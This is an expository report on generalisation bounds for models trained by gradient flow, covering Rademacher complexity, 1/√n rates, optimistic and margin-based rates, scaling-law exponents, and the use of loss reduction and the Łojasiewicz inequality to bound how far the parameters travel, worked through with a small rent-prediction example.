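# How the generalisation of models trained by gradient flow depends on sample size, and bounds that shrink as one over root n

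## Population risk, gradient flow and the three terms of the bound

Generalisation is how well a model's performance on its training examples carries over to new ones. Statistical learning theory studies it mostly by proving that, with high probability over the draw of the training examples, error on new data exceeds training error by no more than a stated amount. Many of the classical bounds on this gap grow with the number of adjustable parameters. Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples and still predict well, so a useful bound for them must depend on another quantity. One candidate is the distance that training moves the parameters from their starting values. Gradient flow, an idealised version of the standard training method, makes this distance easy to analyse, and under suitable conditions it leads to bounds that shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number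 of training examples.

### Training loss and population risk

A problem small enough to solve by hand illustrates the definitions. A city has three districts with equally many flats in each. Every flat in district 1 rents for 0.8 thousand euros a month, every flat in district 2 for 0.6 and every flat in district 3 for 0.5. A model predicts the rent from the district. It has one parameter per district, w = (w₁, w₂, w₃), all zero at the start, and its prediction for a flat in district j is wⱼ. This is linear regression, with an input vector that has a 1 in the position for the flat's district and 0 in the other two. The loss on a flat is half the squared difference between predicted and actual rent, capped at 1 so that it always lies between 0 and 1. Losses never reach the cap during training. The training set holds two flats, one from district 1 and one from district 2.

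The training loss, which many papers call the empirical risk, is the average loss on the n training examples. With all parameters at zero it is (0.32 + 0.18)/2 = 0.25. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the data distribution. Here it is the average over all three districts, and it starts at 0.208. In real problems we don't know the distribution, so we can't compute the population risk and have to use the training loss in its place. The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the training loss.

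With the parameters at (0.8, 0.6, 0), the training loss is zero, but a new flat comes from district 3 with probability 1/3, so the population risk is 0.042. The gap between population risk and training loss is therefore also 0.042. The excess risk is the population risk minus the lowest population risk that any model of the same kind attains. Here it is 0.042 too, because the parameters (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) give a population risk of zero. If rents varied at random within a district, even the best model would make errors, and the excess risk would not include them.

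With three parameters and two examples, the model is overparameterised. Every setting of the form (0.8, 0.6, w₃) fits the training set perfectly, but the population risk of these settings ranges from 0 to 1/3. The starting point and the training method determine which of them training reaches, so the bounds in question depend on the path training takes.

### Gradient flow and gradient descent

Gradient descent lowers the training loss L by repeating the step w ← w − η∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient and η is the step size, or learning rate. If η shrinks while the number of steps grows in proportion, the sequence of points approaches a smooth curve w(t) that solves

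dw/dt = −∇L(w).

This curve is gradient flow, and stopping it at training time T corresponds roughly to stopping gradient descent after T/η steps. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Elkabetz and Cohen, 2021) describes gradient descent as Euler's method, the most basic numerical scheme for differential equations, applied to gradient flow.

Theorists like the flow because calculus applies to it exactly. By the chain rule,

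dL/dt = ∇L · dw/dt = −‖∇L‖².

The right-hand side is never positive, so the training loss never rises. The equation also relates the loss reduction to the size of the gradients along the path. It is an equality, whereas the corresponding statement for gradient descent is an inequality that requires small steps.

In the rent problem, the flow has a closed form, with w₁(t) = 0.8(1 − e^(−t/2)) and w₂(t) = 0.6(1 − e^(−t/2)), which approach 0.8 and 0.6. The training set has no flat from district 3, so the gradient in w₃ is always zero and w₃ stays at its initial value. The training loss is e^(−t)/4, and the parameters follow a straight path of total length 1.

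| Training time T | Training loss | Distance from start | Population risk | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.208 | −0.042 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.39 | 0.103 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.78 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| no limit | 0 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

The gap widens as the parameters travel, although in this case the population risk keeps falling too.

Gradient descent on the same problem multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η/2 at each step. Ten steps of size 0.1 bring the training loss to 0.090, against 0.092 for the flow at T = 1. With η = 3 the parameters overshoot the minimum at each step but still converge, and with η above 4 they diverge. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges along any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η, and here the curvature is 1/2. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, calls gradient flow "oblivious to the learning rate". Because the flow does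 not contain η, it cannot reproduce any effect that depends on step size times curvature.

For neural networks, how closely gradient descent follows gradient flow depends on the network and the step size η. Elkabetz and Cohen prove that gradient descent stays within a chosen distance of the flow up to time T if η is small enough. The permitted η does not depend on T for strongly convex losses, but for non-convex losses it can shrink exponentially with T in the worst case. They also show that, for certain deep networks started near zero, the loss along the flow's path is much closer to convex than in the worst case. In their experiments on simple networks, reducing the step size often changed the trajectory only slightly.

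Gradient descent follows gradient flow less closely when the steps are larger. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a Vision Transformer, a standard image network, on part of the CIFAR-10 image collection with step size η = 0.01. The largest curvature of the loss rose until it reached 2/η = 200 around step 2,900, then stayed near that value. From then on, the parameters oscillated, and the training loss fluctuated in the short run while falling in the long run. Gradient descent on neural networks typically enters this regime, called the edge of stability, and most of its difference from gradient flow arises there. A theorem about gradient flow is therefore more reliable for the earlier part of such a run than for the later part.

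The same limitation applies to the bounds. *From Optimization Dynamics to Generalization Bounds via Łojasiewicz Gradient Inequality* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) extends its distance estimate from gradient flow to gradient descent by dividing it by 1 − ηβ/2, where η is the step size and β is an upper limit on the curvature. At the edge of stability, β is at least 2/η, so the divisor is zero or negative and the estimate no longer holds.

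Unlike gradient flow, practical training also usually computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples, which adds noise, and often uses momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. Theorists have modelled the noise with stochastic differential equations, but Cohen and colleagues point out that these equations reduce to gradient flow when the batch is the whole training set, so they also fail at the edge of stability.

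### Rademacher complexity and the standard bound

If a model is fixed before the data are collected, its training loss is an average of n independent losses and is usually within about 1/√n of its expected value, the population risk. This argument doesn't apply to a trained model, because training chose it for doing well on this particular sample. The usual remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that training loss and population risk are close for every model in a class at once, including the one training picks.

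The price of the guarantee depends on how rich the class is. Rademacher complexity, which Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, used to prove general risk bounds, measures this by asking how well the class can match pure noise. Give each training example zᵢ a random sign σᵢ, plus or minus one with equal chance, and look for the model whose losses g(zᵢ) line up best with the signs:

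complexity = average over the signs of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ).

A class with one function has a Rademacher complexity of 0, because a fixed list of numbers is as likely to agree with random signs as to disagree. The lecture notes *Rademacher Complexity* (Sutherland, 2024) show that the complexity is 1 for a class whose functions take values of plus or minus one and can produce every pattern of signs.

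The standard bound, in the form that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, take over from a textbook, is for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every model in the class satisfies

generalisation gap ≤ 2 · complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The complexity term comes from an argument called symmetrisation, which replaces the population risk with the average loss on a "ghost sample", a second sample of n examples from the same distribution. On average, the worst gap in the class is no larger than the worst difference between the average losses on the two samples. Swapping a real example with its ghost partner flips the sign of one term in this difference, but leaves the distribution of the difference unchanged because both examples come from the same distribution.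 We can therefore give the terms random signs without changing the average worst difference. Splitting the result into one part for each sample gives the complexity twice, which is where the factor 2 comes from.

That argument bounds only the average of the worst gap over all possible samples. McDiarmid's inequality extends the bound to nearly every sample. If a quantity is computed from n independent draws and changes only a little when one draw changes, it is rarely far above its mean. When losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one training example changes the worst gap by at most 1/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ the gap exceeds its mean by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The standard bound uses the inequality twice, with δ/2 each time, first for the worst gap and then to replace the average complexity with the complexity measured on the actual sample. The complexity is multiplied by 2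 in the bound, so the second deviation counts twice, which gives the last term its factor of 3.

For linear models with parameter vectors within distance B of the starting point and inputs of length at most X, the complexity of the predictions is at most BX/√n, regardless of the number of parameters. For any choice of signs, the best parameter vector points along the signed sum of the inputs, and the squared length of that sum is at most nX² on average because the cross terms cancel. In the rent problem, with two inputs of length 1, the complexity is exactly B/√2. Sutherland compares this with an older argument that covers the class with a finite grid of models. For logistic regression with d parameters, the older argument gives a bound with a factor of roughly √(d log n). A further lemma extends the result from predictions to losses by multiplying the bound by the steepest slope of the loss.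 *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) verifies symmetrisation, McDiarmid's inequality and the BX/√n bound in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

At 95 per cent confidence, the last term of the standard bound is about 4.1/√n. With only the two flats in the example, this term is 2.9, so the bound is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1. With 10,000 examples, the term is 0.041.

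### Why the trajectory cannot serve as the class

The standard bound requires the class to be fixed before anyone sees the sample. The class therefore cannot be the single curve that gradient flow follows through a space of perhaps billions of dimensions, because that curve depends on the sample. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) notes that the class may depend on the data distribution, but not on the examples drawn. If the class comes from the training set, the proof fails when it swaps a training example with its ghost partner, because the swap changes the class too and the training and ghost samples are no longer interchangeable.

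To see the error in an extreme case, suppose a learner stores its training examples and has zero loss on each of them and loss 1 everywhere else. Suppose also that fresh examples never repeat old ones. If the class contains only the model this learner produced, the class has Rademacher complexity 0, so the standard bound would put the gap below 0.041 for 10,000 examples, even though the true gap is 1.

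Taking every possible parameter setting as the class is valid but useless for large networks, which can fit random labels and so have close to the maximum complexity. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) say in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that any bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning. Dupuis and colleagues, citing the same 2019 result by Nagarajan and Kolter, say only that it may be. This weaker claim is compatible with the approach of Liu and colleagues, who use a much smaller fixed set. Their set is a ball around the starting point, with a radius large enough that the trajectory stays inside it for nearly every sample. The ball stays the same whatever the data, which affect only where in it training ends up.

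Others let the class depend on the sample and add a term to the bound for that dependence. Leroux and colleagues survey such results and find that in almost all of them the gap is at most about √((complexity + data dependence + ln(1/δ))/n), where the data dependence term measures how much the set of visited models reveals about the sample. This term is difficult to handle for gradient flow. Dupuis and colleagues bound it for a version of the flow with added random noise, but their bound contains the accumulated squared gradient divided by the variance of the noise, so it goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero and the process becomes plain gradient flow.

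Stability offers a way to avoid that term. The set of models visited is stable if replacing one training example barely changes it. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, used this principle to prove a bound that has the standard Rademacher bound as a special case. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) replaces the information terms with a related notion of stability. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to gradient flow. They start with the class of all models that the flow could have produced from any sample the distribution allows. This class is fixed but very large, and they use stability to reduce it.

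### The three terms

Population risk is training loss plus generalisation gap. Putting a bound on the gap into that identity gives the form that the results for gradient flow share:

population risk ≤ training loss remaining at time T + (size of the region reached)/√n + confidence term,

up to constants that depend on the model and the loss. The remaining training loss is the optimisation term. The complexity term is Rademacher complexity with the region around the starting point as its class, and for a ball in a linear model its size is just the radius times the length of the inputs. The confidence term pays for the words "with probability at least 1 − δ"; it falls as the sample grows and rises slowly as δ gets smaller.

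Longer training lowers the optimisation term but raises the complexity term, because the radius grows. Liu and colleagues index the bound by ε, the fraction of the initial training loss that remains when training stops. At ε = 1 no training has happened, so the radius is zero and the initial loss dominates the bound. In the rent problem, ε is e^(−T) and the distance travelled is 1 − √ε, so stopping when a quarter of the loss remains means going half the way. The theorem that fills in the template gives a way to compute the radius when no closed form exists, and the conditions on the loss that keep it finite.

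The complexity term and the confidence term are both divided by √n, but the radius in the complexity term can grow with n. Suppose the city has a million districts and the training set has n flats, each from a different district, with n much smaller than a million. Training moves a separate parameter for each flat from zero to the rent in its district, so the total distance travelled is proportional to √n. The complexity term therefore stays constant as n grows. It should not shrink in this problem, because the rent in one district carries no information about the rent in another, and nearly every new flat comes from a district absent from the training set.

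## Why one over root n is the target rate

In the city with a million districts, the complexity term did not shrink because its numerator grew as fast as its denominator. How small the numerator should be depends on the smallest error a bound could have, which is simplest to work out in a case with no training.

### Testing a single model

Suppose we fix a model in advance and measure its average loss on n fresh examples. The losses are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and each has the population risk as its expected value. Each loss has variance at most 1/4, so the standard deviation of the average is at most 1/(2√n).

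Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a statement about probabilities. For a single loss in [0, 1] and any λ > 0, the expected value of e^(λ × deviation from the mean) is at most e^(λ²/8). The losses are independent, so these factors multiply, which gives at most e^(nλ²/8) for the sum of n deviations. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the average deviates by t or more in a given direction is then at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnt). The best choice, λ = 4t, makes this e^(−2nt²). Setting it equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

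population risk ≤ measured average + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.012. Halving it requires four times as many examples. The term is less sensitive to the confidence level, since lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises it only to 0.021.

Suppose a learner ignores its data and always returns the same model. If that model's losses vary from example to example, its training loss differs from the population risk by an amount of order 1/√n. A bound on the generalisation gap that holds for every learner and every distribution must also hold for this one, so it cannot shrink faster than 1/√n.

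### Two coins

That argument concerns the gap. A separate one shows that the excess risk has the same floor, however clever the learner is.

A coin lands heads with probability either 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ. The learner sees n tosses and must predict the next one, with loss 1 for a wrong prediction. Predicting the likelier side has risk 1/2 − γ and predicting the other has risk 1/2 + γ, so picking the wrong side gives an excess risk of 2γ.

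The order of the tosses doesn't help identify the coin, so the best rule is to guess the coin biased towards the side that came up more often. The number of heads has an expected value that differs from n/2 by γn and a standard deviation of about √n/2. The guess is reliable only when γn is much larger than √n/2, which takes on the order of 1/γ² tosses.

Let n be 10,000 and γ be 0.0025. One coin gives 5,025 heads on average and the other 4,975, each with a standard deviation of 50. The side that comes up more often in the sample is then the wrong one to predict about 31 per cent of the time. Each wrong choice adds 0.005 to the risk, so the expected excess risk is about 0.0015, or 0.15/√n. Setting γ = 1/(4√n) gives about 0.15/√n for every large n, and no other rule has a lower average excess risk over the two coins than predicting the majority side.

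This problem has only one parameter, so the lower bound does not come from model size. The bound limits guarantees that hold for all distributions, so faster rates are still possible on distributions with less noise. It applies to every learner. Gradient descent has further lower bounds, which belong with the discussion of stability.

### Counting parameters

The oldest way to extend Hoeffding's inequality to a trained model is to apply it to every model that training could return. If there are N possible models and we allow each bound to fail with probability δ/N, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ, and the error term becomes √(ln(N/δ)/(2n)). A network with p parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32p) settings, so ln N is at most about 22p. Finer arguments avoid counting bits but still leave a term of order √(p/n), up to logarithms.

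For a network with p = 10 million parameters and n = 50,000 training images, √(p/n) is about 14, so the bound is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1. √(p/n) is above 1 for every overparameterised model. Reducing it to 0.1 for this network would take a billion images.

Attempts to weaken the dependence on the number of parameters, p, often help only smaller models. *Characterization of Excess Risk for Locally Strongly Convex Population Risk* (Yi, Wang and Ma, 2022) improves the classical √(p/n) rate to 1/√n for certain non-convex problems. Its bound has an extra term, exp(−n(c − p/n)), which is small only while p/n, the number of parameters per example, stays below a constant c. The constants in the proof put c below one parameter per hundred examples.

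In *Towards Better Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Optimization for Nonconvex Learning*, Lei compares the gradient of the training loss with the gradient of the population risk. For smooth losses, the bound on their difference at the trained model is of order √(training loss × p/n), so fitting the data closely tightens the bound, but it still depends on p. This dependence disappears when the loss depends on the parameters only through their inner product with a feature vector. For that case, earlier work gave a bound proportional to the radius of the parameter ball divided by √n, which Lei sharpens.

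Some structure of this kind is necessary. Yi and colleagues cite a known lower bound of order √(p/n) for convex problems in general, so a better proof cannot always remove the parameter count p from the classical result.

The target for gradient flow is therefore a bound of the form constant/√n, where the constant may depend on quantities such as the distance travelled and the length of the inputs, but not on p or n. Such a bound would cover a model chosen from all those training can reach, and would be only a constant factor larger than the bound for testing one model fixed in advance. The bound BX/√n for linear models has this form as long as the radius B does not grow with n. If B grows like n^(1/4), the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), and if B grows like √n, it does not shrink.

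### When the error falls faster

The two-coin argument needs labels that are close to random. When losses are usually near zero, their average fluctuates much less. A number between 0 and 1 with mean L has variance at most L, so the average of n such losses is typically within about √(L/n) of its mean, which is far below 1/√n if L is small. In the extreme case, a fixed model classifies all n fresh examples correctly. A model with error rate r does this with probability (1 − r)^n, which is at most e^(−rn), so with confidence 1 − δ the error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.0003, about a fortieth of the 0.012 from Hoeffding's inequality.

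Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, extended this effect to whole classes of models. They assume a loss that never goes below zero and is H-smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most H per unit change in the prediction. Let L* be the lowest population risk in the class, and write the Rademacher complexity of the predictions as √(R/n). For the linear models above, R is B²X². For the model with the lowest training loss in the class, they prove that, up to logarithmic factors,

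excess risk ≤ HR/n + √(HRL*/n).

The reason is that a smooth, non-negative loss is nearly flat wherever it is small. If its value at some point is f, its slope there is at most √(4Hf), because a steeper slope would carry the loss below zero before it could level off. With the steepest slope of the loss as a factor, the standard argument gives L ≤ L* + 2 × slope × √(R/n) for the population risk L. Putting √(4HL) in place of the slope gives

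L ≤ L* + 4√(HLR/n).

Solving this for L bounds the excess by 16HR/n + 4√(HRL*/n). The rigorous proof is harder because a low average loss does not guarantee a small slope at every example. The resulting bound includes a factor of log³ n and a numerical constant for which Srebro and colleagues give only an upper limit of 100,000. The theorem therefore establishes a rate but does not give a useful numerical bound for a data set of ordinary size.

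The dominant term in the formula changes at n = HR/L*. If HR = 100 and L* = 0.01, the first term dominates up to about 10,000 examples, and the excess falls like 1/n. After that, the second term dominates and the excess falls like 1/√n. Rates of this kind are called optimistic because they are fast only if the best achievable loss is small.

Both conditions, smoothness and low noise, are necessary. To show that smoothness is, Srebro and colleagues construct a problem that resembles the city of districts. There are 2n equally likely districts, and the rent in each is either 1/√n above or 1/√n below a known average. A parameter vector of length √2 predicts all the rents perfectly, so L* = 0 and the radius does not grow with n. But from n examples the learner sees at most n of the 2n signs. If the loss is the absolute error, which has a kink at zero, then for some choice of signs the learner's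 risk is at least 1/(2√n). With squared error, the risk from not knowing the remaining signs is only about 1/(2n).

In the noisy case, a fraction q of the examples have labels drawn from a coin with bias 0.2/√(qn), and the rest are trivial to predict. With probability at least 1/4, the majority label in the sample differs from the coin's more likely label, and the excess risk is then above 0.4√(q/n). Since the best achievable loss L* is proportional to q, this excess is of order √(L*/n), so the bound must include that term.

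Strong convexity, which means that a function curves upwards at no less than some fixed rate in every direction, also gives a rate of 1/n, but mainly for small models. With p parameters and squared loss, the excess risk is of order p/n even if the labels are noisy, but this is no help when p exceeds n. For linear models limited by the length of the parameter vector instead of by p, Srebro and colleagues show that the excess risk can still be of order √(L*/n), so the strong convexity of the squared loss does not improve the rate.

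Yi and colleagues obtain a rate of 1/n for convex problems whose population risk has curvature of at least λ around its minimum. Their bound contains a factor that grows like 1/λ⁴. In the city with a million districts, each parameter affects one flat in a million, so λ is 10⁻⁶ and the factor is 10²⁴.

### ReLU networks with a margin

The recent fast rates for neural networks rely on a margin. They apply to networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a, and to two classes labelled plus and minus one. Each example's feature vector is the gradient of the network's output on that example with respect to the parameters, evaluated at their starting values. The rates assume that some unit vector separates the classes in these features, meaning that for every training example, the label times the inner product of the unit vector and the feature vector is at least μ, the margin.

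Under this assumption, there is a good model near the starting point. Moving the parameters by about (2 ln T)/μ in the separating direction reduces the logistic loss, a standard smooth loss for classification, to 1/T or less. Gradient descent then stays within a distance of order (ln T)/μ of that model. In the notation of the optimistic bound, R is about 1/μ² and L* is close to zero, so we should expect a risk of order 1/(nμ²).

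It took some years to prove a bound of order 1/(nμ²) for ReLU networks. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) contains a bound of order 1/(μ²√n) for networks with one hidden layer. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, reached 1/(nμ²), but only for smooth activation functions and on average over samples. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved it for ReLU with high probability. With μ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the 2019 bound is 1 and the 2026 bound is 0.01.

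Combining the optimistic bound with Ji and Telgarsky's complexity estimate gives 1/(nμ⁴). Lei and colleagues remove the extra factor of 1/μ² by dividing the neurons into two groups for each example. A few neurons have an input so close to zero that they could switch on or off as the parameters move through the ball, and a crude estimate is enough for those. The others don't switch, so they respond linearly to changes in the parameters, and the complexity bound for linear models applies to them. The theorem requires a training time proportional to n and a width that grows only as a power of log n, but also as 1/μ⁸.

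Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, prove a risk bound of order D⁶/(nμ²) for networks with D layers. Earlier bounds for deep networks had either a rate of 1/√n or a factor exponential in the depth. The theorem requires a width of at least order n³D¹⁶/μ⁸, times the input dimension and some logarithms. With 1,000 examples and three layers, n³D¹⁶ alone is about 4 × 10¹⁶ neurons per layer. Both this theorem and that of Lei and colleagues bound the population risk averaged over all training steps, not the risk of the final model.

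Li and colleagues also ran an experiment on inputs with d coordinates, where the label depends on the first two coordinates and the others are random signs. For this problem μ is known to be about 1/d, so the theory predicts a risk of order d²/n. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and found a test error of about 0.15 d²/n, both when they varied n with d = 6 and when they varied d with n = 64. The agreement is encouraging, given that the width was far below what the theorem requires. But with d = 6 there are only 64 different inputs, and a random sample of 64 contains about 63 per cent of them. A table that memorises the examples would also improve quickly on this problem, so it is a weak test of how networks generalise to unseen inputs.

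### Regression, where the target function sets the rate

With noisy labels the best achievable loss is not zero, and the rate depends on how hard the target function is to fit. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, prove an excess risk of order

n^(−2s/(2s + c))

for deep ReLU networks and squared loss, up to logarithms. Here s measures how smooth the target function is, relative to what a very wide network learns easily. The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how many directions the data effectively occupy, and c = 1 always works. The exponent comes from balancing two errors. After training time T, the part of the target that training has not yet fitted contributes about T^(−2s), and the noise it has fitted contributes about T^c/n. The two are equal at T = n^(1/(2s+c)).

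With s = 1/2 and c = 1, the best training time is √n and the excess risk falls like 1/√n. At this value of s, a parameter vector of finite length represents the target exactly in the limit of infinite width, and the radius B stays fixed as n grows. The rate is n^(−2/3) for a smoother target with s = 1 and n^(−1/3) for a rougher one with s = 1/4. No method can improve on these exponents for all targets of the given smoothness. The required width is again far larger than in practice. For s = 1/2 and c = 1, it must grow at least like n^7.5 for the network to behave almost like a linear model.

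Rates get much worse if all we know about the target is that its slope is bounded. For that case, Zhou and colleagues list an earlier result for networks with one hidden layer, where the excess risk is of order n^(−2/(2+d)) for inputs with d coordinates. With d = 10 this is n^(−1/6), so halving the excess risk takes 64 times as much data.

The rate can be faster when data vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, as real data often do. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang and colleagues (2025) study ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with steps small enough to stay out of the edge-of-stability regime. If the data lie on a mixture of low-dimensional balls, the rate depends on the dimension of the balls rather than the number of coordinates. The rate slows as the data concentrate near the surface of a sphere.

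### Gap, excess risk and test loss in real learning curves

Published learning curves usually show the total test loss, which estimates the population risk. We can split that risk in two ways:

population risk = training loss + generalisation gap = best achievable risk + excess risk.

The three quantities can fall at different speeds. A language model trained on each piece of text only once has a gap close to zero, because every batch is new to it, yet its excess risk may be large. The total test loss levels off at the best achievable risk, even if the excess risk keeps falling like 1/√n.

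Estimates of the exponent therefore depend heavily on the assumed floor. Suppose ten times as much data lowers the test loss from 2.4 to 2.2. If the floor is 2.0, the excess has halved and the exponent is 0.30. If the floor is 1.8, the exponent is 0.18. Fitting a power law to the total loss, with no floor, gives 0.04.

For language models, the best-known fit comes from the Chinchilla experiments at DeepMind in 2022, which varied both model size and amount of text. The formula is

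test loss = E + A/N^a + B/M^b,

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. E is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data, and the second term is the cost of a finite model. The third term is the closest counterpart of the excess risk as this report defines it, because it measures the distance to the best model of the same size. It is not a pure statistical error, though, since in a single pass more text also means more training steps.

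*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits 235 of the 245 published data points, with separate terms for width and depth, and finds a data exponent b of 0.34 ± 0.01. The fit in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) implies that b is about 0.37. That paper also shows that generic regression methods predict the Chinchilla losses better than the formula does, and that the exponents seem to vary with model size. *Skaling* (2026) fits a formula in which model size and data interact, and gets a smaller E. The second decimal of these exponents is therefore unreliable, but all of them are below 1/2.

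In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of data by ensuring that neither model size nor computing power limited performance. They trained small transformers from scratch on varying amounts of TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They derived exponents of 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for WikiText from the text itself, and found them consistent with the measured curves.

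| Rate or fit | Exponent | Data needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 1 | 2 times |
| 1/√n | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Chinchilla data, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | 0.37 | 7 times |
| Chinchilla data, *Neural Scaling Universality* | 0.34 | 8 times |
| TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues | 0.185 | 42 times |
| WikiText, Cagnetta and colleagues | 0.141 | 136 times |

The rows for language models are not fully comparable. Cagnetta and colleagues derive an equation for the loss above the floor, but they fit their power laws to the measured loss, which in effect treats the floor as small. As the example with 2.4 and 2.2 shows, this lowers the fitted exponent and may explain part of the difference from the Chinchilla fits. The models Cagnetta and colleagues trained also made effective use of only a few tens of tokens of context, and they leave open whether the theory holds for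 current models with trillions of training tokens. For image data, the discussion of how the bounds behave as n grows returns to the measurements on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

The derivation shows how a slow curve can arise from errors that each shrink like 1/√n. To use a word k tokens back, a model must detect the correlation between tokens at that distance. With M tokens of text, the sampling noise in that correlation is of order 1/√M, as in the coin problem. In TinyStories the correlations fade like k^(−0.88), so the furthest usable distance grows like M^(1/1.76). Doubling this distance takes 3.4 times as much text, but it removes only about 20 per cent of the remaining excess uncertainty about the next token, because that excess falls like k^(−0.325). The excess therefore falls with the amount of text like M^(−0.185), where 0.185 is 0.325/1.76.

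A constant/√n bound on the excess risk would eventually fall below such a curve, so it cannot hold for this kind of data if the power law continues. A valid bound with √n in the denominator would need either a numerator that grows with n or a remaining training loss large enough to keep the bound above the curve. For an exponent of 0.185, such a numerator would have to grow at least as fast as n^0.315.

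## From loss reduction to distance travelled

For gradient flow, the numerator of the bound depends mainly on how far the parameters travel. This distance has no closed form for neural networks, but it can be bounded using the training loss, which is easy to record.

### The energy identity

Integrating dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² over the training time T gives

L(0) − L(T) = ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇L‖² dt,

where L(t) is the training loss at time t. This is the energy identity. The left side is the loss reduction. The parameters move at speed ‖∇L‖, so the right side is their squared speed added up over time. The identity holds for every differentiable loss, convex or not. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, uses it to show that at some moment before T the gradient norm is at most √(loss reduction/T), which is 0.07 for a loss reduction of 0.5 and T = 100.

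Path length is the speed itself added up over time. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average speed is never more than the square root of the average squared speed, so

distance ≤ path length ≤ √(T × loss reduction).

In the rent problem we can compare this with the true distance:

| Training time T | Loss reduction | Distance from start | √(T × loss reduction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
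| 3 | 0.238 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The bound is close at first, but it keeps growing after the loss has stopped falling. This happens because it uses only the total loss reduction, and parameters that move slowly at a constant speed until time T could produce the same total. In the rent problem, the parameters slow down exponentially.

For some losses, the parameters keep moving indefinitely. Suppose a single parameter w starts at zero and the loss is e^(−w). The flow is then w(t) = ln(1 + t), and the loss is 1/(1 + t). The loss reduction never exceeds 1, but w goes to infinity. At T = 10⁶ it has travelled 13.8, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is 1,000. So no bound on the distance that depends only on the loss reduction can hold for all training times.

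The loss e^(−w) is convex but has no minimum. If a convex loss has a minimum, gradient flow in d dimensions has finite length. Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas (2021), in *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow*, credit Manselli and Pucci with a limit of 2^(2d log d) times the distance between the end points. This limit is too large to be useful for a model with thousands of parameters. In infinitely many dimensions, the length can be infinite. *A qualitative difference between gradient flows of convex functions* (2023) describes an older construction in which the flow of a convex function never settles and its path is infinitely long. A useful limit needs a condition that does not involve the number of parameters.

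### The Łojasiewicz inequality

Moving the parameters a short distance along the flow lowers the loss by ‖∇L‖ times that distance. A path can therefore be long only if the slope is shallow while there is still loss to remove. The Łojasiewicz inequality limits how shallow it can be:

‖∇L‖ ≥ c (L − L∞)^θ,

where L∞ is the value that the training loss approaches along the path, c is positive, and θ lies between 1/2 and 1, with 1/2 included and 1 excluded. When the remaining loss L − L∞ is small, a larger θ allows a flatter slope.

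The case θ = 1/2 is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Textbooks usually write it as ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μ(L − L∞), which gives c = √(2μ). In the rent problem the slope is √L at every point, so the inequality holds with c = 1. For the loss w⁴ the slope is 4|w|³, which equals 4L^(3/4), so θ is 3/4 and c is 4. More generally, w^(2k) has θ = 1 − 1/(2k). Exponents below 1/2 cannot occur at a minimum where the curvature is finite, because if the curvature is at most β, the slope is at most √(2β(L − L∞)), by the same argument that produced the optimistic rates.

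Strong convexity implies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, as Chewi proves. The inequality also covers losses with many minimisers, such as the rent problem with its flat direction w₃, and some non-convex losses. If it holds everywhere, with the lowest possible loss in place of L∞, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Liu and colleagues require it only along the path, so their version also applies to training that ends at a stationary point with some loss left over.

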